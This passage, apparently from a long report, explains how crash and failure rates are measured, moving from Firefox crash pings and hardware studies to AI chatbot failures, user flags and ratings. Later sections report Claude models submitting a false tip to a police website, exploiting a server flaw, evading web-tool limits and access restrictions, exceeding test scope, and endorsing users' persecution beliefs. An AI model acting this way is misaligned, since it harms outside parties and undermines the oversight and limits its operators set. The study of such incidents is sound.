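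Mozilla could wait for data on enough hours of use before raising an alarm, but a serious fault might reach a large share of users in the meantime. *Better or worse* also suggests comparing each new version with the usual pattern for a new release. The older measure, crashes per user, was also unreliable just after a release, because crash reports arrived immediately but the count of active users lagged by a day or two.

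### Comparing pings with reports

Mozilla receives far more crash pings, which Firefox sends automatically, than full reports. *Crash pings (Telemetry) and crash reports (Socorro/Crash Stats)* gives daily counts for a week in September 2020:

| Date | Crash pings | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | 2,125,677 | 88,167 |
| 23 September | 2,060,468 | 90,203 |
| 24 September | 2,036,839 | 89,072 |
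| 25 September | 2,159,750 | 87,587 |
| 26 September | 1,501,101 | 65,025 |
| 27 September | 1,575,065 | 64,199 |
| 28 September | 2,185,548 | 93,169 |

Mozilla recorded about 24 pings for every report, so the number of reports was 4.2% of the number of pings. This isn't the share of crashes that users report, because Mozilla discards most of the reports it receives. Mozilla accepts only 10% of reports from the desktop Release version, according to its *Crash pings*. If all the reports in the table came from that version, users would have submitted about ten times as many, equal to 42% of the pings. The real figure is probably lower, because Mozilla doesn't discard reports from groups such as Beta users at the same rate.

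A proper submission rate requires a numerator and denominator from the same source. *Crash report submission* recommends using telemetry for both, dividing the number of times users tried to submit a report by the number of crashes.

The table also shows why exposure, meaning how much people use the software, matters even when the crash count is nearly complete. Pings fell by about 27% on Saturday and Sunday, 26 and 27 September, probably because people used Firefox less and almost certainly not because it became more reliable.

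Mozilla can correct for discarding nine out of ten Release crash reports because it knows the proportion. Mozilla's *Add "weight" field to crash reports allowing to compensate for throttling* warns that, without a correction, reports from other versions have ten times the weight of those from Release. Counting each accepted Release report as ten fixes this. Mozilla can't use the same correction for users who decline to send a report, because the proportion who decline varies by type of crash and has to be measured.

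Changes to these procedures can increase the number of reported crashes even when the software doesn't crash more often. In September 2024, Mozilla stopped discarding reports of crashes in several background processes. Mozilla's *Avoid decimating background process crash reports on release desktop* records almost 100 such reports in the next 50 minutes, compared with four in the 50 minutes before. Firefox's published crash rate rose in 2011 because Mozilla had started to include crashes of plugins and web pages. An engineer projected that asking more Beta users for their unsent reports would raise the number of reports from 80–400 an hour to 533–2,666.

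### How Mozilla counts crashes now

Mozilla now uses pings to measure stability and full reports to diagnose problems. In *New crash ping dashboard now available*, Franchuk (2024) told Mozilla's developers that reports were fewer and "far more biased" than pings, and were not the best way to find the most common crashes. Mozilla's automatic system for flagging those crashes still relied on reports, but he said the company planned to change it.

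Pings are so numerous that Mozilla analyses only some of them in detail. According to its *Crash Ping Lifecycle*, Mozilla processes every ping from Beta and from Nightly, an even earlier test version. It takes a random sample from Release, of about 5,000 pings for each combination of operating system and process type. Franchuk put the sampling error at less than about 1.5%, with 99% confidence. Mozilla can calculate that error because it selects the pings at random, whereas voluntary reports are not a random sample.

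Pings contain too little information to diagnose some crashes, so Mozilla has also built a way to request specific reports. *Crash Reports On-Demand* describes how Mozilla uses pings to find common crashes, after which Firefox asks some of the people who had them to submit the full reports saved on their computers. One engineer remarks that a single report is enough, though several from different kinds of computer can help. These requests are especially useful for background crashes, because users would otherwise have no reason to know that a report exists.

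Pings still miss some crashes. People who turn off telemetry don't send them, and Mozilla's *Crashes* states that no single system records every kind of crash. One of Mozilla's measures counts sessions that ended unexpectedly, but it misses crashes in the first minute after Firefox starts, before the browser has saved the necessary information. Pings can also arrive twice, so analysts have to remove duplicates before counting.

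Faults in the reporting software can affect automatic data too. The speaker at FOSDEM showed a graph of Firefox crashes that fell twice, although Firefox hadn't become more stable for its users. The first drop, a small one, came when Mozilla released a new crash reporter that initially didn't work properly. The second came when Mozilla moved Windows 7 users to a long-term support version that the graph didn't cover.

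### Computers that never restart

Hardware failures are harder to count than browser crashes because a broken computer may be unable to send a report. In *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011) studied failures of processors, memory and disks using two Microsoft databases. ATLAS received a report whenever Windows restarted after a crash. RAC received regular status reports, which also covered periods without crashes, from computers whose owners had joined a customer feedback programme.

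The researchers used RAC to calculate how likely a computer was to fail, following about 950,000 machines for eight months in 2008. Of those that ran for at least five days in total, one in 330 crashed because of a fault in the processor or closely related parts. The researchers could not have calculated that rate from ATLAS alone, because it had no record of computers that never crashed.

The researchers could also adjust for differences in use. Desktop computers ran for 35% longer than laptops, so they would likely have more failures even if they were equally reliable. The researchers therefore counted only failures in the first 30 days of running time, on computers that ran for at least that long. One in 120 desktops had a processor crash, compared with one in 310 laptops.

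Both databases recorded a hardware fault only if it crashed Windows, so they missed faults that crashed a single application or silently changed a number in a spreadsheet. For memory errors, the researchers could be confident of the cause only when a single bit had changed in the core code of Windows, which took up about 1.5% of a typical computer's memory. Multiplying the number of errors by 67 to estimate the total for all memory would assume that faults are spread evenly, which Nightingale and colleagues caution against.

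The most serious failures were also missing. Windows can send a crash log only after it restarts, so a computer with a permanent fault that crashes it whenever it starts may never send one. In the data, it would look much like a computer whose owner had stopped using it. Status reports don't solve this, because a broken computer can't send those either. The researchers therefore describe their failure rates as conservative.

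They consider selection bias the biggest weakness of their method. People chose whether to take part, and those with unreliable computers may have been more or less willing than others. As a check, the researchers compared the two databases, which people joined in different ways. They ranked 34 categories of hardware failure, covering over 99% of all such failures, by how common they were in each. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The formula, when there are no ties, is:

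**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

Here *n* is the number of categories and *d* is the difference between a category's positions in the two rankings. With 34 categories, a correlation of 0.92 means the squared differences add up to about 524. A typical category is therefore about four places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other.

This is good evidence that the two databases roughly agree on which hardware failures are common. The researchers argue that it also suggests both are representative of computers in general, since two groups recruited in different ways would be unlikely to have the same bias. But both groups were volunteers, and the same kind of person might have joined either one. Neither database could include computers that never restarted, so their agreement is not evidence of how many such computers there were.

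The correlation also is not evidence that the failure rates are correct. If volunteers' computers had twice as many failures of every kind as other people's, the categories would be in the same order as in the general population and the correlation could still be 0.92, but every failure rate would be twice the general population's.

### Fewer crashes in total, more for most people

Even an accurate failure rate can be misleading if a few users have most of the failures. In the hardware study, computers ran for an average of 6.6 years between failures across all the computers. Once a computer had failed, the average fell to 13.5 days, so few owners would have had an experience close to the overall average.

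Firefox crashes also seem to be unevenly spread across users. A Mozilla blog post from around 2010 used data on sessions that ended without a normal shutdown, a rough measure of crashes that also includes power cuts. Users averaged 1.4 such sessions, but 49% had none and 70% had at most one. It follows that the remaining 30% averaged about four each and accounted for 85% of the total.

The post points out that Mozilla could reduce the total number of crashes by 10% while 80% of users had more of them. With invented figures for 100 users, this could happen as follows:

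| | Crashes before update | Crashes after update |
|---|---|---|
| 80 users with few crashes | 1 each, 80 in total | 2 each, 160 in total |
| 20 users with many crashes | 46 each, 920 in total | 37 each, 740 in total |
| All users | 1,000 | 900 |

Mozilla could not check for this in its crash reports because it could not trace them to individual users. The post proposed a separate study of volunteers willing to share more data, though they might not be typical Firefox users.

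Mozilla now also measures crash incidence, the share of users who have at least one crash. In the FOSDEM speaker's example of 100 users, if one person's browser crashes five times, the crash rate is 5% but the incidence is 1%. Mozilla watches incidence most closely, so one computer with bad memory can't make Firefox look much worse.

In the example above, the median number of crashes per user would reveal the problem by rising from one to two. Incidence would not change, since all 100 users had at least one crash both before and after the update. Mozilla can calculate the median because its telemetry includes an identifier for each installation, which lets it tell which crashes happened to the same user.

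## What counts as a failure when an AI system does not crash?

A computer can detect a crash without any information about what the program is for. If a program tries to use memory that doesn't belong to it, the processor signals an error, and the operating system stops the program and can start a crash report. A fixed time limit is enough to detect a frozen program. When a chatbot misreads a lease, there is no error signal, because the software produces wrong answers the same way it produces right ones. Someone has to compare the answer with the lease to find the mistake.

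Crashes and AI failures differ in four ways that affect how people can count them:

| | Crash | AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is a failure | The operating system, by a fixed rule | A user, an expert, the developer or someone else affected, who may disagree |
| When it becomes visible | Usually within seconds | At once, months later or never |
| Who is in a position to notice it | The software, and usually the user | Sometimes the user, sometimes only an expert, the developer or an outsider |
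| What unit of exposure fits | Runs or hours of use | Messages, conversations, tasks or users, depending on the failure |

Measuring failures per hour works for a browser, which can crash at any moment while it is open, but works poorly for a chatbot, because someone may leave a conversation open all day and send two messages.

### Ten conversations, five failure rates

Suppose five people have ten conversations with a chatbot, and an expert later checks every reply. Ana and Cara each need two conversations to finish one task.

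| | User | Task | Replies | False replies | User satisfied? | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Letter to landlord | 2 | 0 | Yes | Continued in 2 |
| 2 | Ana | Letter to landlord | 6 | 0 | No | Right |
| 3 | Ben | Tax deadline | 4 | 1 | Yes | Wrong |
| 4 | Ben | Recipe | 2 | 0 | Yes | Right |
| 5 | Cara | Spreadsheet formula | 10 | 5 | No | Continued in 6 |
| 6 | Cara | Spreadsheet formula | 4 | 0 | Yes | Right |
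| 7 | Dev | Train fares | 3 | 1 | Yes | Right |
| 8 | Dev | Translation | 2 | 0 | Yes | Right |
| 9 | Eve | Lease clause | 5 | 0 | No | Right |
| 10 | Eve | Parking rules | 2 | 1 | Yes | Wrong |

The failure rate could be anything from 20% to 80%:

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false reply | 8 | 40 replies | 20% |
| A task that ends with a wrong result | 2 | 8 tasks | 25% |
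| A conversation that leaves the user dissatisfied | 3 | 10 conversations | 30% |
| A conversation with at least one false reply | 4 | 10 conversations | 40% |
| A user who receives at least one false reply | 4 | 5 users | 80% |

All five rates are correct. The 30% and the 40% look similar but count mostly different conversations. Ana disliked the tone of an accurate letter, and Eve disliked an accurate explanation of her lease. Ben and Eve were happy with wrong answers. Only Cara's first conversation both contained false replies and left the user dissatisfied.

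The best unit to count depends on the type of failure. Counting replies works well for isolated factual mistakes. For a coding agent, it makes more sense to count tasks, since the user mostly cares whether the final code works. Counting users is better for harm that builds up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot's advice.

Conversations also vary in length. If each reply has a probability *p* of being a failure, independently of the others, the probability that a conversation of *n* replies contains at least one is:

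**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With *p* at 2%, the chance that a conversation contains a failure is 10% for five replies and 64% for fifty. A redesign that encouraged longer conversations would raise the failure rate per conversation even if the replies were as good as before. The rise would be smaller if mistakes came in clusters, as they did for Cara. This can happen when a chatbot misunderstands a request and keeps building on the misunderstanding.

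### Failures that users see

Users are often the only people who know what they wanted from a conversation. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) therefore collected ChatGPT conversations together with the user's purpose, a note on how the conversation went and a rating from 1 to 5. They recruited 26 students through course announcements at a university in the northeastern United States and offered them entry in a raffle for six $50 gift cards. The students used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submitted conversations, good or bad, that they thought worth reflecting on.

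The researchers could analyse 194 conversations from 25 of the students. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal. By that definition, 45 conversations (23%) failed. The average rating was 3.02 for conversations with a failure and 4.54 for those without.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
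| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Student dissatisfied for unclear reasons | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated prompts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or inability to do the task | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or poor sources | 1 | 4.00 |

The participants chose what to submit, and the researchers told them to leave out sensitive conversations, so the 23% isn't ChatGPT's failure rate for students in general. The figures are more useful for comparing ratings with outcomes. Only about 12 of the 194 conversations had a rating of 1 or 2, so a developer who counted only those as failures would have missed at least 33 of the 45 failures.

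Ojewale and colleagues could recognise most failures only by reading the conversation alongside the student's note. One student sent 16 follow-up prompts and rated the conversation a 4. The conversation looked productive, but the student's note described ChatGPT as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". AI developers who store full conversations may still lack this information.

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison in these data. Students reported failures in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts and in 12% of those with a single prompt. Ojewale and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long conversations indicate difficulty, but long conversations also give ChatGPT more chances to fail. The published averages imply about 665 prompts in total in the longer conversations and 75 in the single-prompt ones. That works out to roughly 5 failures per 100 prompts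 in the longer conversations and 12 per 100 in the single-prompt ones. The rate for the longer conversations is probably too low, because the researchers recorded at most one failure per conversation.

### Would two reviewers agree?

Two of the researchers labelled every conversation independently, then discussed their disagreements until they had settled them all. The agreed labels give little indication of what a single reviewer would have found, or of how often two reviewers would agree without discussion.

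Disagreement between reviewers can change the failure rate considerably. Suppose two people review 100 conversations. Both mark the same 10 as failures, and each marks another 10 that the other considers fine. Each reviewer finds a failure rate of 20%. The combined rate is 10% if both reviewers must mark a conversation for it to count as a failure, and 30% if one is enough.

These reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 conversations, which sounds respectable. But two people who each marked 20 conversations at random would agree on 68 of them on average, mostly because both would leave the majority unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

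**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters most when failures are rare. If each reviewer marked 2% of conversations as failures at random, they would agree 96% of the time.

Reviewers are likely to agree more often when they know what the user wanted. Ojewale's team read each student's purpose and note before reading the conversation. One student thought a piece of writing "still sounded very AI", and without the note the team would have had little reason to count it as a failure.

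Knowing the user's goal doesn't settle disagreements about harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties of running a public catalogue of harm involving AI. It cites earlier work arguing that intangible harm is inherently hard to assess, and that differences in how people identify it can make measurements inconsistent. The database also accepts "near harm", so some of its entries might not count under a stricter definition.

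### Errors that look right

MonitrLLM relied on students to notice factual errors, so the seven it reports are a minimum. A student who believed a false answer would have reported a success. Even the errors that students noticed had a higher average rating than misunderstandings or fruitless conversations, perhaps because students noticed only part of what was wrong.

To study errors that people miss, researchers have to know where the errors are. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that had been instructed to include plausible mistakes. When participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, the chatbot defended a wrong ranking. When they summarised a scientific article, it altered 11 facts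 from the article, and when they planned a trip to Copenhagen, it gave them 20 false details, such as incorrect admission prices.

In the article and trip tasks, the researchers counted the planted mistakes left in each person's final answer. In the ranking task, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot. People who relied heavily on the chatbot in the trip task often pasted whole paragraphs without editing them, five or six times a minute. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

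Some participants hesitated over the survival rankings, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer. Anyone trying to detect failures from user behaviour could mistake this for a problem that the chatbot had resolved.

The experiment may exaggerate how many errors people miss in ordinary use. The researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that people would need the chatbot's help, and the chatbot stood by its mistakes when challenged. But participants knew they might be paid less if they didn't take the work seriously, while someone planning a real trip may check even less until they reach the ticket office.

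Some kinds of mistake are also harder to see than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people noticed flaws in a model's written reasoning. They were worst at detecting omissions, possibly because readers fill in missing steps themselves, as they do in everyday arguments. Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain the missed errors, because detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded people who had answered quickly.

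People in the study were also less likely to detect a flaw when they agreed with the model's conclusion or trusted it. If the same is true of chatbot users, they will disproportionately report errors in answers they already disliked. Answers with popular conclusions could contain weak arguments just as often but draw few complaints.

### Answers that people like but that serve them badly

Users can like a response because of what is wrong with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude emphatically endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

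Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. A developer who defined success by ratings would count these conversations as better than average.

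The researchers measured potential harm, using an automated judge that can make mistakes. Conversations seldom show whether a user's beliefs changed, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI. Someone who asks for a blunt opinion and receives one may have exactly what they wanted. The rating can't establish whether this is a failure, because that depends on whether the system should satisfy the request or protect the user's longer-term interests.

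### Harm that appears later

Users sometimes change their minds about a response. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or former partners, and many regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." The same person might have sincerely given Claude's draft a thumbs-up at first and a thumbs-down the next day.

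In another group of about 50 cases, people had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers could detect such harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they would miss someone who regretted a message a week later and told only a friend.

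Delayed harm also makes new systems look safer than old ones. Suppose 1% of conversations with each of two versions eventually cause harm, and users discover half of these cases in the first month and the rest over the next five. A version released one month ago would appear to have a failure rate of 0.5%, compared with 1% for a version released six months ago. A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of time for problems to appear.

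For some harms, even the start and end are unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process, and that the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family, which would make the count far higher.

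### Harm to people outside the conversation

An AI failure can harm someone who never used the system. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing, though it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

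*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, and Fortune reports that it told the police on Wednesday 7 October. The police had been unaware of the tip, which the system had marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They then found it in the website's records and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the problem, and it notified the police nine days after discovering it.

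No user was present to press a thumbs-down button. The police could have complained, but the spam filter blocked the false tip before they saw it. Anthropic had the record of what Claude did, so only Anthropic was well placed to find the failure.

The case also shows why a failure is different from the harm it causes. A system should not send the police false information about a killing, whether or not a filter catches it. If the filter had let the tip through, Claude's behaviour would have been the same, but the consequences could have been much worse. A definition based on actual harm might exclude the case because the tip wasted little or no police time, and a definition based on whether Claude completed its task might count it as a success.

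The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

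Harm outside a test can be frequent under particular conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the 21% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary conversations.

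Some harm outside the system has no identifiable victim to report it. Paeth and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms, which may amplify misinformation or inequality across thousands of people, none of whom could point to a particular injury. Reviewers might never find this kind of failure by checking individual conversations or recommendations, since each one could look harmless.

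### Failures that leave a trace

Software can identify some AI failures without a person judging them. It can recognise many refusals from their wording and record when a tool returns an error or code fails its tests. Coding agents produce many such signals.

The signals still need interpretation. A refusal may be the correct response to a dangerous request. A coding agent may break a test halfway through a task and repair it later, so the final result is more informative than the number of failures along the way. Code can also pass every test and still do something the user didn't want.

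An error log can even make correct behavior look worse than a failure. In most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If a website blocks a request and Claude stops, the log contains an error even though Claude behaved correctly, but if Claude gets around the block, the last entry may record a success.

The students' conversations suggest how much automatic signals might miss in everyday chatbot use. A program that looked only for refusals would have found at most one of the 45 failures. If it had treated every follow-up prompt as a sign of failure, it would have caught about 36 but also raised about 83 false alarms.

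Automatic traces work better when developers know what they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that incident only in August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

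The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, is almost meaningless as a failure rate. Claude could not have broken into an outside system without internet access, so most of those transcripts probably don't count as exposure. Among the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of access, the rate is one in 2.3 million. The original 141,000 transcripts, in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, contained three incidents, a rate of one in 47,000.

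## Do user flags overstate or understate how often an AI system fails?

User flags can overstate or understate the failure rate, depending on which figure someone calculates from them. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and fails in 5% of them. Users flag 2% of the failures. They also flag 0.1% of the successes, perhaps because they disliked a correct answer or pressed the wrong button.

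| | Conversations | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Successes | 950,000 | 0.1% | 950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.195% | 1,950 |

Dividing flags by conversations gives 0.195%, about one twenty-sixth of the true failure rate. But an engineer who reads the flagged conversations will find that 51% of them are failures, ten times the true rate.

As before, *f* is the failure rate, *p* the probability that a user flags a failure and *q* the probability that a user flags a success. The number of flags per conversation is again *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*, and it follows that:

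**share of flags that are failures = fp / (fp + (1 − f)q)**

The number of flags per conversation will usually be far below the failure rate *f*, because users flag so few failures. In this example, it would overstate *f* only if users flagged more than about 5.2% of successful conversations.

Suppose users flag a fraction *p* of failures and a fraction *q* of other conversations. The share of flags that are failures overstates the failure rate whenever *p* is greater than *q*, because the odds that a flagged conversation is a failure equal the odds for all conversations multiplied by *p*/*q*. Here 5% of all conversations are failures, which is odds of 1 to 19, and *p* is 20 times *q*. The odds for flagged conversations are therefore 20 to 19, so about 51% of them are failures.

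Developers who also collect thumbs-ups can calculate the share of ratings that are negative. If users give a thumbs-up to 0.5% of successes and 0.2% of failures, developers will receive 4,850 thumbs-ups alongside the 1,950 flags. Anyone who assumed these ratings were representative of all conversations would conclude that 29% had gone badly.

### Fewer flags from a worse model

Now suppose the developer releases a new model that fails in 6% of conversations. Its mistakes are more convincing, so users flag only 1% of them.

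| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Flags on failures | 1,000 | 600 |
| Flags on successes | 950 | 940 |
| Total flags | 1,950 | 1,540 |
| Share of flags that are failures | 51% | 39% |

Failures have risen by a fifth, but flags have fallen by 21%. The share of flags that mark actual failures has also fallen, so both figures wrongly make the new model look better.

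Even if flags give the wrong level of failures, they can still show the trend, but only if users remain equally likely to flag a failure. In this example, a drop in that probability from 2% to about 1.7% would hide the entire increase in failures.

Users could become less likely to report mistakes even if the mistakes don't change. In *Critical or Compliant?*, the experiment on flawed reasoning, people who trusted the model were less likely to detect a flaw. As a chatbot's reputation for accuracy grows, it might therefore receive fewer flags for the same errors.

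Flags can misstate a trend even if users' habits don't change. If users still flagged 2% of failures after the failure rate rose to 6%, there would be 2,140 flags, about 10% more than before, even though failures had risen by 20%. Total flags rise more slowly than failures because they include flags on successful conversations, which barely change in number.

### How often do users rate a response?

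Users of AI products rate only a small share of responses, but the share varies widely. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own programmers. Its random sample covers 372 programmers who each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 responses (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

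Even if each of those 120 conversations came from a different person, at least two thirds of the programmers rated nothing in nine weeks. The researchers say this is because people have little reason to interrupt their work to press a button.

Feedback rates were much higher for BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of its users gave at least one rating, and 19% of conversations contained one. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. BlenderBot was a research project, so its users may have been unusually willing to help.

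The BlenderBot researchers also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages, with three people judging each message and the majority deciding. This makes it possible to compare flags with an independent estimate of the failure rate:

| | BlenderBot |
|---|---|
| Messages with a thumbs-down | 2.2% |
| Thumbs-downs as a share of all ratings | 46% |
| Messages that crowdworkers judged bad | 16.9% |

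If the crowdworkers were right, the number of thumbs-downs per message understated the failure rate almost eightfold, while the share of ratings that were negative overstated it nearly threefold. Users flagged at most 13% of the bad messages, and fewer if some of the thumbs-downs were for good messages.

The crowdworkers' judgment is an imperfect standard because they may not have known what each user wanted. BlenderBot was also much weaker than current chatbots. Its most common faults were nonsensical and off-topic replies, which users can recognise more easily than a subtle error in a tax calculation.

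Surveys give a different impression of how common feedback is. Figures from Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey imply that about 400 of 526 ChatGPT users (76%) had rated a response at some point, and only 48 of them said they did so rarely. But people who answer surveys may be more willing than other users to give feedback, and someone who has rated one response in a year can truthfully say they have done so.

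### Complaints that never reach the button

Users often express dissatisfaction in their next message without rating the response. Nam and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the sentiment of every message that followed a response from Cider Chat. About 7% of all messages (roughly 2,500) were negative and 1% were positive. By comparison, users submitted 200 ratings in total.

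To check the classifications, two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. Their final labels matched the model's in 75% of cases overall and 85% for negative messages. At first the model wrongly classified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it separate the programmer's own words from the error log.

*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people experience AI assistants, counts six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sampled sessions:

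| Sign of dissatisfaction | Number found |
|---|---|
| User repeats the request | 10,337 |
| User rephrases the request | 4,773 |
| User moves on too quickly to have read the response | 756 |
| User complains in writing | 199 |
| User dismisses the response | 187 |
| User presses the dislike button | 65 |

Written complaints were three times as common as dislikes, even though typing a complaint takes more effort than pressing a button. Users who are already typing their next message may find it natural to complain there.

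The repeated requests are harder to interpret, because people also repeat a request when they want another version of a good answer or when their first request left something out. If every repeated or rephrased request were a failure in a separate session, 38% of sessions would have failed, compared with the 0.16% that the dislike button suggests. The true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

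Users show the same tendency to complain in public chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS, which comes from a website where people compare models. They marked each message after the first that contained feedback, such as a correction or a request for missing information.

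In WildChat, 30 of 34 users' second messages contained feedback, as did 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and most of it was negative. These shares overstate how common feedback is in conversations generally, because the sample left out people who asked one question and never replied. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier collection of examples that contained feedback. Some of the "negative" messages were mild, such as a request to label the *y*-axis of a chart.

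Automatic counts of such feedback can be badly wrong. When Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as containing it, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. These errors partly cancelled out, but its total would still have been about 41% too low.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just leave. A developer who relied on written comments would therefore think users were mostly unhappy, but rating buttons can give the opposite impression. In a sample of rated conversations with Claude, described below, about four in five ratings were positive. Neither comments nor ratings capture the failure when a user believes a false answer and leaves without giving feedback.

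### Which conversations do people rate?

Ratings may still show which tasks an AI system handles badly. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed two random samples of US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. One sample was about 100,000 of all conversations, and the other was 100,000 that users had rated. They sorted both samples into 332 categories of work activity from a US government database of occupations.

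In the rated sample, the common activities rated most positively included writing and editing, choosing or buying products, and researching health or law. Visual design and data analysis were among the least positively rated. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether Copilot completed the user's task in each conversation in the random sample. Across activities, the correlation between the completion rate and the share of positive ratings was above 0.75.

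This suggests that the ratings identified Copilot's weaker areas reasonably well but, as with the two databases of hardware failures, it doesn't show that their failure rate was right. Users and GPT-4o-mini may also make some of the same mistakes, such as accepting a polished answer that is wrong. In a separate test on WildChat conversations, human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other about whether the AI had completed the task.

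Tomlinson and colleagues based most of their analysis on the random sample because they thought the ratings could be strongly biased. For example, people who do certain kinds of work might be more critical than others, which would make that work look harder for Copilot than it is.

Claude's users also seem to rate an unrepresentative set of conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied whether Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They applied the same AI classification to a random sample of conversations from one week in December 2025 and to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025.

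By November 2025, about 5% of rated interactions had a mild risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In the random sample a month later, the figure was about 1.7%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Users showed moderate signs of being in a vulnerable state in about 4% of rated interactions and 1.8% of random ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of rates directly because users choose what to rate, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much that choice could affect the rates.

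Trends in the rated sample are also hard to interpret. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, but over roughly the same period, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion became more common in the sample, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

One possible explanation is that Claude became better at basic tasks. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, 400 of them because Claude's code didn't work, and 50 of the other 600 involve a risk of distortion. If a better model reduces the coding complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the same 50 conversations rise from 5% of it to about 7%.

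A change in the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase, because the risk also rose within topics such as relationships and health. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started giving ratings.

### Failures that users reward

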